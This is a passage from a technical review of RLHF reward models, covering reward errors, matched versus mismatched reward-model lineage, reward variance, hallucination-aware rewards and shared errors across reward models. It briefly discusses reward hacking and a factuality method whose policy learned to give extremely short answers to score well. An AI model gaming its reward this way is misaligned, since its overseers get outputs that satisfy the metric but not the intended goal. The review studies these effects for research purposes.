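where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. A response becomes more attractive when its reward is above average, and the push is proportional to how often the policy already produces it.

Suppose a policy repeats a popular myth 70% of the time, gives the correct answer 5% of the time and gives various other wrong answers otherwise. Training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the reward model has the same error and gives the myth 1 and everything else 0, the average reward is 0.70. The myth is then pushed up by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the correct answer is pushed down by 0.035. If the reward model instead gives 1 only to the correct answer, that answer is pushed up by 0.0475 and the myth is pushed down by 0.035. If it also gives 1 to a strange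 false answer that the policy produces 0.1% of the time, the strange answer gets only a fiftieth of the correct answer's push.

Shang and colleagues call this last kind of error benign. They prove that if the true and learned rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either produces nearly the same policy. The guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as that length grows, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. The result supports the worry about shared blind spots, because a shared misconception leads to scoring errors on the policy's most common responses. An unrelated reward model may make just as many errors, but they do less damage at first if they fall on responses the policy rarely produces.

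Errors can also be benign when a response's reward is below the policy's initial average, since training generally won't favor that response. The exception is the best response, which needs a high reward to become more common. A shared misconception can therefore do harm both by giving a false answer a high score and by giving the correct one a low score.

A reward model can do harm even if it scores the correct answer above the myth. Suppose it gives the correct answer 1, the myth 0.5 and everything else 0. The average reward is 0.40, so the myth gets a push of 0.07 and the correct answer only 0.03. Shang and colleagues show that undeserved middling scores like this can make a policy stall around a common bad response, even though the reward model ranks the best one first. Scoring a misconception only somewhat below the correct answer may therefore not be enough to correct it efficiently.

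Some reward errors speed up training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. When training used these true rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stagnated there. When the researchers instead gave the mediocre response an incorrect reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The rarer the best response was at the start, the more time this error saved. A reward model that is too harsh on vague but acceptable answers could help in the same way, if the policy sometimes produces a better one.

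The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exactly calculated updates, so Shang and colleagues also tested the ideas on real language models. They trained four models with 1 to 3 billion weights against 13 reward models, and compared ways of predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement. One measure ignored a wrong ranking if all the inferior responses scored below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy leaves out other properties that affect training, such as how widely the scores vary across the policy's responses.

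Giving more weight to errors on probable responses did not consistently improve the predictions. This is some evidence against relying heavily on the theory's account of common and rare errors, but the researchers chose the 13 reward models for their range of benchmark scores and did not compare related models with unrelated ones. In the main experiments, they also used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward, so if ArmoRM and a tested model shared a misconception, the resulting score was counted as correct.

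## Training runs with matched and mismatched reward models

Malik and colleagues trained one policy 17 times, each time with a different reward model. Reward models from the policy's lineage improved it far more than those built on another descendant of the same pretrained model. The researchers concluded that developers should base a reward model for PPO on the policy's lineage. The runs support that advice for this policy, but don't show that shared knowledge is why those reward models worked better.

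### One policy, 17 reward models

Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used PPO on prompts from the Tulu preference data, with a KL penalty of 0.05. The reward models differed in base model, training data and settings. They all used the policy's tokenizer because mixing tokenizers complicates the training code, which ruled out reward models built on Qwen. Malik and colleagues averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

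The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The table shows the results by type of reward model. The two right-hand columns average different sets of tests, so their numbers are comparable only within each column.

| Reward models | Number | Score on the reward model benchmark | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
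| Tulu base, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Tulu base, flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The nine sound Tulu-based reward models raised the policy's average by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the three Llama-based ones raised it by 0.4 to 2.3. Some of these reward models can be compared more closely because they had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. Among those trained on the Tulu data and a second collection, Skywork, the policy averaged 60.4 with a Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones. Among those trained on the Tulu data alone, it averaged 59.5 and 60.3 with two Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with a Llama-based one. Results for reward models with the same base and listed recipe differed by at most 1.3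 points, so gaps of 3 to 6 points are probably not noise, even with only three mismatched runs. The gap also remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with mismatched reward models using a weaker KL penalty of 0.0325.

Among the nine, benchmark accuracy made little difference to the policy's score. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Tulu 3 8B DPO scored a similar 60.3. The Allen Institute trained it on the same preference data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. One reward model trained on flipped labels scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, yet it improved the policy as much as the best Llama-based one did.

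The two reward models trained only on Skywork data shared the policy's lineage but still fell 1 to 4 points short of the nine. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference between the Skywork prompts and those used in PPO. The responses may also matter, because the Tulu preference data includes some generated by Tulu 3 8B SFT. Either way, mismatched training data can cause some of the same loss in performance as mismatched lineage.

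### The opposite order in best-of-n

The same reward models also chose among 16 responses that Tulu 3 8B SFT had written to each prompt. In this test, the Llama-based reward models did better, averaging 54.7 to 56.4, while the nine Tulu-based ones averaged 48.0 to 53.8. The Llama-based models also led by 1 to 3 points when the training recipe was the same.

The Llama-based reward models were therefore good at recognizing the Tulu policy's better responses. If they had lacked knowledge needed to judge this policy, they should have chosen badly here too. Their advantage is what we would expect if shared blind spots were a problem, since a reward model with different fine-tuning might catch errors that one more closely related to the policy accepts. But they also scored higher on the benchmark, whose responses came from about 20 models, so their greater general accuracy is enough to explain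 the advantage. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-n results had a correlation of 0.87.

An effect that appears in PPO but not in selection must come from something specific to PPO. Selection depends only on which response ranks first. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those the policy produced at the start. This could lead to reward hacking, which typically makes quality rise and then fall. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would have kept its higher score, but the policies trained with Llama-based reward models never improved much.

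PPO's value function could also explain differences between matched and mismatched runs. Developers often initialize it from the reward model, as OpenAI did for its summarizer. A reward model from another lineage might then initialize the value function poorly, and the policy would learn slowly even if the reward model's final scores were sound. Best-of-n uses no value function, so it would be unaffected.

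### What the two lineages had in common

Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same pretraining and differ only in their later training. Touvron and colleagues' argument for Llama 2 was about knowledge acquired in pretraining, and in that sense the "mismatched" reward models had the same knowledge as the policy.

Reward models from the two lineages were about equally good at detecting false statements. One part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the accurate response from four. Among reward models trained on both preference collections, the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 74.3% of the time, and those built on the SFT, DPO and final versions of Tulu 3 8B were right 73.3% to 76.4%. With the Tulu data alone, the figures were 75.4% for the Llama base and 72.4% to 74.3% for the Tulu ones. Yet the two lineages differed greatly in how much they improved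 the policy. The PPO result therefore concerns post-training lineage and isn't evidence that shared knowledge caught errors. The average over nine tests also doesn't measure how often a reward model accepted a false claim.

The reward model didn't have to start from the policy's exact checkpoint. Two of the nine reward models started from the final Tulu 3 8B model, which had gone through DPO and then reinforcement learning after SFT. They took the policy to 59.8 and 59.9, about as far as those built on the SFT checkpoint. Whatever made the difference evidently survived the two extra stages of training. It could be style or format. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, but they did not test whether this preference affects PPO.

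The experiment also used only one policy, so every reward model from the policy's lineage was also built on Tulu. Tulu-based reward models may work better in PPO whichever policy they train. Ruling this out would require also training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with reward models from both lineages and checking whether the order reverses. Malik and colleagues did use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate responses for best-of-n, but it answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference.

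### The spread of the scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation that involves neither knowledge nor ancestry. They argue that a reward model must separate the responses a particular policy is likely to write. They measure this separation by the reward variance:

variance = the sum over all responses y of π(y) × [r(y) − V]²

As before, V is the policy's average score. If all the likely responses score close to the average, r(y) − V is small for each of them and training hardly changes their probabilities. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 10 times larger. This holds however accurately the reward model ranks the responses.

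Suppose a question has three possible responses: a wrong answer, a plain correct answer and a polished correct answer. Two reward models, A and B, rank them in the same order but with different gaps between their scores.

| Response | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain and correct | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Polished and correct | 0.90 | 0.72 |

If a policy gives the wrong answer half the time and the plain correct one half the time, and never writes the polished one, its average score is 0.12 from A and 0.40 from B. The variance is 0.0004 with A and 0.09 with B. At the start of training, the push toward the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 with A and 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 with B, 15 times as strong. In best-of-n sampling, though, A and B would select the same responses.

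The advantage reverses for a policy that splits its responses equally between plain and polished correct answers. The variance is about 0.14 with A and 0.0001 with B. A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another without being more accurate or having more knowledge.

With a KL penalty, a narrow spread of rewards limits how much the policy can improve. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.05, A's gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^0.8, about 2.2, so its probability can rise from 50% to only 69%. B's gap of 0.60 multiplies the odds by more than 160,000. Lowering β to 0.0325 would raise the limit for A to 77%. The rerun with a weaker penalty changed β too little to rule out a narrow spread as the cause of the Llama-based reward models'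 poor results.

This explanation fits the pattern of good selection and weak training, but it's untested on the 17 reward models because Malik and colleagues did not report the models' reward variance. The theory also doesn't predict that reward models from a policy's lineage will give that policy's responses more widely spread scores. It proves only that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

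Razin and colleagues' experiments show that reward variance depends on more than the starting checkpoint. They built five reward models from one SFT checkpoint of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and varied the proportion of prompts whose training comparisons used the policy's own responses. Raising this proportion from none to all increased the variance from 0.31 to 0.63, on a common scale, and accuracy on the policy's responses from 59% to 66%. A developer may therefore be able to increase variance by changing the comparisons instead of the checkpoint. The choice of comparisons could also help explain why the reward models trained only on Skywork data did worse in PPO than others built on Tulu.

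They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They used ArmoRM as the true reward and divided its scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked. Training with this reward model improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the reward models in this experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one epoch. In similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41. Averaging variance with accuracy usually predicted improvement better than variance alone, so variance seems to be one of several factors that matter.

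### Reward models from other families

A reward model can improve a policy without sharing its lineage. Razin and colleagues trained six policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four publicly available reward models, and all 24 combinations raised the true reward. The best reward model varied with the policy, but the pattern did not consistently follow model family. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 worked best for Pythia-2.8B, an unrelated model, while one built on Gemma 2 was narrowly ahead for the smaller Pythia-1B.

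As in the Tulu experiment, how well a reward model worked depended on the policy's post-training. Two of the policies came from the same pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned one themselves, and the other was Meta's official instruction-tuned version. A reward model built on Llama 3 and trained with the older Tulu 2 recipe produced the largest improvement in the first policy and the smallest, by a narrow margin, in the second. Since the two policies had the same pretraining, knowledge from pretraining can't explain why the reward model's ranking changed.

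A wide spread was not enough to produce a large true improvement. An early reward model built on Gemma had the widest spread for all six policies, but it was less accurate than the others, so it produced the smallest or second-smallest true improvement for each policy. The measure of true improvement may favor Llama-based reward models, because ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 8B.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that reward models can work across model families. They introduced POLAR, a pair of reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion weights, initialized from InternLM2.5, a language model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Before training POLAR on human rankings, they trained it to tell whether two responses came from the same policy. In PPO, POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer.

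Dou and colleagues used POLAR to train four policies and measured the average change on 20 benchmarks. They did the same with several conventional reward models, which don't use a reference answer. Two of these came from the Skywork project, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Gemma 2 27B.

| Policy | Average before PPO | With POLAR-7B | With Skywork 8B (Llama 3.1 base) | With Skywork 27B (Gemma 2 base) |
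|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.5 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.4 | +9.0 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.0 | +6.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.5 | +6.0 | +1.6 | +2.2 |

POLAR-7B improved the unrelated Llama policy more than it improved InternLM3, a later model in its own family. A reward model from another family can therefore produce large improvements in PPO. But POLAR can compare a claim with the reference answer, so it relies less on having learned the fact. Imitating the reference answers does not explain the improvement. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned policies directly on the same answers, InternLM3 and the smaller Qwen policy did not improve, and the larger Qwen policy gained only 1.3 points.

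The two Skywork columns are a fairer test of shared pretraining, because neither reward model had reference answers. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 had no clear advantage with the Llama 3.1 policy, and it improved Qwen2.5-7B slightly more. It trailed the Gemma-based reward model by 0.2 points on the Llama policy and by 0.4 to 0.8 on the other three. The Gemma-based model is more than three times as large, which complicates the comparison, but the smaller gap on the Llama policy might reflect a slight benefit from shared pretraining. That benefit would be well under a point, compared with the gaps of 3 to 6 points in the Tulu experiment. On the knowledge benchmarks, the Llama policy stayed at 49.4 with the Llama-based reward model and rose to 50.0 with the Gemma-based one, so shared pretraining gave no visible help there.

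A reward model built on the same base model as the policy doesn't necessarily judge the policy's responses well. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built both policies and reward models on Llama 2 7B and trained them to answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They had two policies of different quality answer 1,000 questions and asked people which answers they preferred. Their best reward model agreed with people only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With versions built on larger Llama 2 models, up to 70 billion weights, agreement stayed between 60.4% and 60.7%. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects differences between people. Lu and colleagues didn't test a reward model from another family on the same answers, so their results don't show whether the shared base contributed to the low agreement.

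Lu and colleagues use "seamlessness" to mean how well a reward model and a policy fit together on a given prompt. To measure it, they find responses that the reward model misjudges, then multiply the size of each misjudgment by the probability that the policy would write that response. This resembles Shang and colleagues' point that errors on likely responses do the most damage. Removing the 20% of prompts that scored worst on this measure improved the trained policy's performance by up to 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The version of the measure that worked best used GPT-4 to write the bad responses. A developer can therefore improve the fit by choosing different prompts, without changing the checkpoint either model started from.

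Updating the reward model during training is another option. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes R2M, which makes small, repeated updates using information from the current policy. These updates are meant to stop the policy from exploiting the same weakness throughout a run. A good initial match between the two models may matter less if the reward model can adapt as the policy changes.

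### The cost of tying the reward model to the policy

A developer who always builds the reward model from the policy's lineage gives up the chance to use a better base. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, estimated how much accuracy this loses. They trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion weights, as reward models on the same small preference dataset and tested them on the original RewardBench. Llama 3 models were the most common base among the benchmark's top entries. Replacing the Llama model with the best base of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better.

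Ahrabian and colleagues did not train any policies with these reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, large differences in accuracy among sound reward models from the policy's lineage barely changed the result, so a developer using PPO might lose little by choosing a base model that yields a less accurate reward model. Lower accuracy would matter more in best-of-n sampling, where accuracy predicted performance well. A developer could therefore reasonably use one reward model to train a policy and another to choose among its responses.

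The accuracy lost by using a matched base also depends on the benchmark and the training data. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, the reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 84.2, slightly ahead of the 83.2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Malik and colleagues used more preference data and a harder benchmark, and got 68.2 for the Tulu base and 72.8 for the Llama base. Ahrabian and colleagues also found that the later stages of Tulu's training lowered the score, to 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 for the final model. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which had no chat training, scored 72.9. The fine-tuning stage can therefore affect accuracy about as much as the choice of model family.

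Malik and colleagues suggest taking the data and settings used to train a high-scoring reward model and applying them to a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage. This recovers whatever accuracy comes from the data and settings, but not what comes from the base model. On their mathematics questions, for example, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, while one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained on the same preference data scored 57.9%.

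## Do reward models with the policy's knowledge catch false statements?

Llama 2's developers predicted that a reward model would not favor the chat model's hallucinations if the two had the same knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) partly tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They used PPO to train policies built on Llama 2 7B against two reward models that shared its pretraining, then counted the policies' false claims. One of the reward models greatly overrated responses about unfamiliar subjects despite the shared pretraining.

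### How fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

Policies can learn to hallucinate when their training examples contain facts they don't know. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models faced this risk when they were trained on the largest one's responses. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that a model's tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as it learns examples containing new facts.

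In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested the idea with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers kept its correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on each set of answers separately. Training on the larger model's answers produced on average 125% more wrong answers than training on its own. After five passes through the data, it gave 1,134 wrong answers instead of 426. It also gave more correct answers (7,475 instead of 6,614), because it admitted ignorance less often. Even so, it was wrong on 13% of the questions it attempted, compared with 6% when trained on its own answers.

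Kang and colleagues describe what a network learns from unfamiliar examples as an intelligent "blind guess". The network can't work out the right output for each example, but it can reduce its training loss by giving them all the same output, the one that does best on average. For a reward model, that output is roughly the average label of its unfamiliar training examples.

To check this, they trained reward models on two datasets to predict whether answers to exam and trivia questions were right (1) or wrong (0). In both datasets, half of the familiar examples had right answers. The unfamiliar examples all had right answers in the first dataset and wrong answers in the second. As new questions became less familiar, the reward models trained on the first dataset moved toward predicting 1 and those trained on the second moved toward predicting 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

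### Two reward models built on Llama 2 7B

For the main experiment, Kang and colleagues collected biographies and plot summaries from Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned for the task, and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using the same prompts. They labeled the responses with FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into individual claims and checks each one against retrieved sources. A response earned +2 for every true claim and −3 for every false one. They trained one reward model on the Llama 2 samples and another on the GPT-3.5 samples, each with 10,000 labeled examples per task.

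These labels make the blind guess important. If a reward model can't check a claim and guesses that it is true with probability p, the claim's expected contribution to the score is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is positive when p is above 0.6. Suppose 80% of the unfamiliar claims in the training data are true. The reward model then adds an average of 1 point for each claim it can't check, and the policy gains by inventing more of them. If only 20% are true, each such claim costs 2 points, and the policy does better to leave it out.

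The reward model trained on GPT-3.5 samples scored responses about unfamiliar subjects far above their true scores, while the one trained on Llama 2 samples did not. Kang and colleagues call a reward model "conservative" if it avoids such overestimates. The table shows the average share of stated facts that were true, before and after PPO.

| Policy | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
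| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 samples | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B samples | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two PPO policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model's advantage came from its policy stating fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong about the short films but invented much less than the supervised model did.

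The policy and both reward models started from Llama 2 7B. The appendix doesn't name the checkpoint, though it describes the same training procedure for both reward models. The base model is named in the first version of the paper (2024), which also states that the two PPO setups differed only in the reward model's training data. That version reported slightly lower shares for biographies, 0.50 and 0.59, in the same order. The experiment shows that a shared starting checkpoint doesn't prevent overestimated rewards. Because neither reward model came from another base, it doesn't test whether sharing a checkpoint helps.

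Matching gaps in knowledge may not explain the whole gain. Llama 2's samples also resemble the responses the reward model must score during PPO, and Razin and colleagues found that training on the policy's own responses improves a reward model's accuracy. The exam and trivia tests support the blind-guess explanation more directly, because the researchers changed only the labels of unfamiliar examples in those tests. However, they didn't use those reward models to train a policy.

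### Unknown facts and confident misconceptions

Kang and colleagues' method still relies on the reward model sharing knowledge with the model that generates its training responses. Both started from Llama 2 7B, so when the reward model lacked knowledge of a subject, the generating model usually made up claims about it, and FActScore gave those claims low labels. When GPT-3.5 generated the responses instead, they could include true claims that a reward model built on Llama 2 couldn't check, and the high labels on those claims trained it to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

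Llama 2-Chat's training had part of this arrangement, since Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons of responses from their latest chat models. But pairwise labels are less suited than FActScore's labels to teaching caution. If both responses contain made-up claims, lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The reward model therefore learns to penalize unfamiliar claims only if labelers prefer responses with fewer of them.

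Caution doesn't help much against a misconception that the checkpoint represents as firmly as a fact. A reward model trained this way learns that claims it doesn't recognize are usually false and claims matching its knowledge are usually true, so it will tend to accept a wrong date that both networks learned in pretraining, unless the labeled examples happen to correct that error or a similar one. Kang and colleagues' results can't show how often this happens, because their measure of a question's unfamiliarity, the number of errors the pretrained model made on it, counts a repeated misconception the same way as scattered guesses.

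### Later reward models that rely on internal knowledge

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) took an approach similar to Kang and colleagues' and compared it with retrieval. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a pretrained Qwen2.5 model and split them into claims, which a larger Qwen model checked against Wikipedia. The team then fine-tuned the same pretrained model to predict which claims were true, and used it as a reward model, without retrieval, during the policy's training.

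On tests with equal numbers of true and false claims, these reward models were 82% to 83% accurate at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The pretrained models had already reached 78% to 82% when given a few examples in the prompt, so most of the ability came with the checkpoint. This is good evidence for Llama 2's premise that inherited knowledge can help detect false claims. But the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the reward models accepted 21% to 23% of the false claims and 87% to 89% of the true ones, and larger models were hardly better at rejecting false claims. Li and colleagues also excluded claims from the training data if Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted them. On prompts drawn from Wikipedia topics, such claims made up nearly a third of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims, and they probably include many invented details about obscure matters.

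The table compares policies trained from the pretrained 14-billion-parameter model. FActScore measures the share of supported claims in biographies. LongWiki is a separate set of questions, and its recall score is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32. For the last column, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with the pretrained model's on another set of questions, LongFact.

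| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Preferred to pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Retrieval-based FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Internal truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Internal truthfulness plus checklist | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The internal reward model raised precision much more than retrieval did, partly because the policy stated fewer facts. GPT-4.1 usually preferred the pretrained model's answers. To counter this, Li and colleagues added a reward for covering a checklist of facts from the pretrained model's answers that Wikipedia supported. Recall recovered, but some of the precision gain disappeared.

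The internal reward's advantage over retrieval is not consistent. When the policy started from a fine-tuned reasoning model, the retrieval reward produced higher LongWiki precision than the internal reward with the checklist, 64.7% against 59.7%, but much lower recall. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied both the reward model's training labels and the verdicts in these evaluations. If it misread a Wikipedia passage, the reward model could learn the mistake and the evaluations could count it as correct.

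Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained model's knowledge may be wrong and that training within its limits could reinforce the mistakes, which they rely on the Wikipedia labels to correct. This should work for a misconception that appears among the training claims, since the reward model is trained on it with a false label, but they don't report how well the correction carries over to misconceptions outside the training claims. They also didn't try a reward model from an unrelated base, so the gains don't show that sharing a base with the policy works better than training a different model on the same labels.

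A checkpoint may represent a claim as doubtful even when its written judgments don't show it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) trained probes, small networks that predict some property of a text from a model's hidden states, on a frozen copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. When a probe flagged a claim in the policy's response, the policy had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the result. Choosing the best of 256 attempts by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by the same Gemma model's written grades. A developer who asks a model whether its own claim is true may therefore miss knowledge that a trained reward model could use.

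The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the policy making fewer errors. The rest came from inserting retractions and corrections while the policy was writing. The policy made as many claims per response as before (about 63), so unlike the policies Li and colleagues trained only on truthfulness, it didn't improve by saying less. During these tests, the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations at the chosen threshold, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The missed 44% could include shared misconceptions, but Prasad and colleagues don't sort the misses by cause.

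They used the policy's starting checkpoint for a practical reason. They write that the hidden states could come from a different model, but that probes trained on the original Gemma also work on the trained policy, so only one model has to run after training.

### Rewards that check outside sources

Other developers compute the reward using sources that neither network has memorized. *OpenReward* (2025) calls reliance on internal knowledge a "fundamental limitation" of reward models and adds search tools. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects an unaided language-model judge because judges hallucinate too. Its reward, which later work calls FactGRPO, counts how many claims in a response are supported by retrieved evidence. *KnowRL* (2025) instead checks each factual claim in the policy's reasoning against a knowledge base, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) retrieves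 evidence and then passes or fails the whole response. By 2026, external checking was common enough that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used two such rewards as its representative reinforcement-learning baselines.

The main drawback of checking statements against outside sources is that it is expensive and slow. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,818 for their probes. Li and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to score a response with their internal rewards and 10.6 seconds with FActScore, even when they ran the checks in parallel.

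External checking doesn't guarantee a more truthful policy either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five published methods, including KnowRL and FactGRPO, and none of the published results held up in full. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method and compared the results on common tests. No method improved substantially on the original model. One method, FAITH, scored well on biography precision because it had learned to give extremely short answers. The runs used LoRA adapters and reduced training budgets, so longer training might do better. The study also didn't cover the methods of Li and colleagues or Prasad and colleagues.

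Rewarding supported claims can favor true statements that don't answer the question. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of supported claims in a biography. The trained policy included irrelevant ones in 36% of its biographies, no more often than the other methods that produced full answers, so the run doesn't show that training made the problem worse.

Amatya and colleagues also had two people audit 300 verdicts from VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. Where the auditors agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Assuming VeriScore accepted half of these claims, it accepted about 4% of the unsupported ones and 73% of the supported ones. Li and colleagues' internal reward models accepted 21% to 23% of false claims and 87% to 89% of true ones. The comparison is rough because the claims and standards of proof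 differ, but it suggests that external checking accepts fewer false claims and rejects more true ones for lack of evidence.

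## Errors and preferences that reward models inherit from a common base

A reward model can inherit biases as well as facts from its checkpoint. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the influence of base-model biases among the open questions about reward models. Researchers have since compared reward models built on the same base with reward models built on different ones. They rarely included a policy from the same base, so their results mainly test whether preference training leaves the checkpoint's faults in place, which is one premise of the worry about shared blind spots.

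### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues isolated the effect of the checkpoint by changing only random seeds. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). The architecture and text collection stayed the same, but the seed determined the starting weights and which sample of the text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

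The 25 models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more when picking the best of many responses. In the table, one reward model (the ranker) picks the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and other reward models of the same size score its choice.

| Size | Ranker's own score | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
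|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Choosing the summaries that a reward model ranks highest favors those it overrates, so the ranker's scores for its choices are too high. Reward models with the same pretraining overrated many of the same summaries. At 3 billion parameters, the ranker scored its choices 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining did, and models with the same pretraining scored them 0.28 higher. Reward models from the same checkpoint therefore shared about half of the excess. At the two smaller sizes, they shared over 70%.

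Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap does not disappear with scale, and it persisted in both tasks they tested this way. On the dialogue task, though, the common share fell from 64% at the smallest model size to 41% at the largest. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

Shared pretraining also affected which response scored highest. When two of the largest reward models each scored 16 Reddit summaries, they gave the same one the top score 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't. Random picks would match about 6% of the time. During PPO, the reward models' rankings diverged further as the policy changed, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

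These gaps probably understate how much error reward models share through a common origin, because they capture only the errors peculiar to one pretraining run. A myth repeated throughout the text collection would likely reach all five pretrained models, so they would all make the same mistake and the comparison would not reveal it.

### What an ensemble can average out

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can combine several into an ensemble. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built one from copies of a single pretrained model. They gave each copy its own random final layer and trained it on a random half of the comparisons. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the results were disappointing, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

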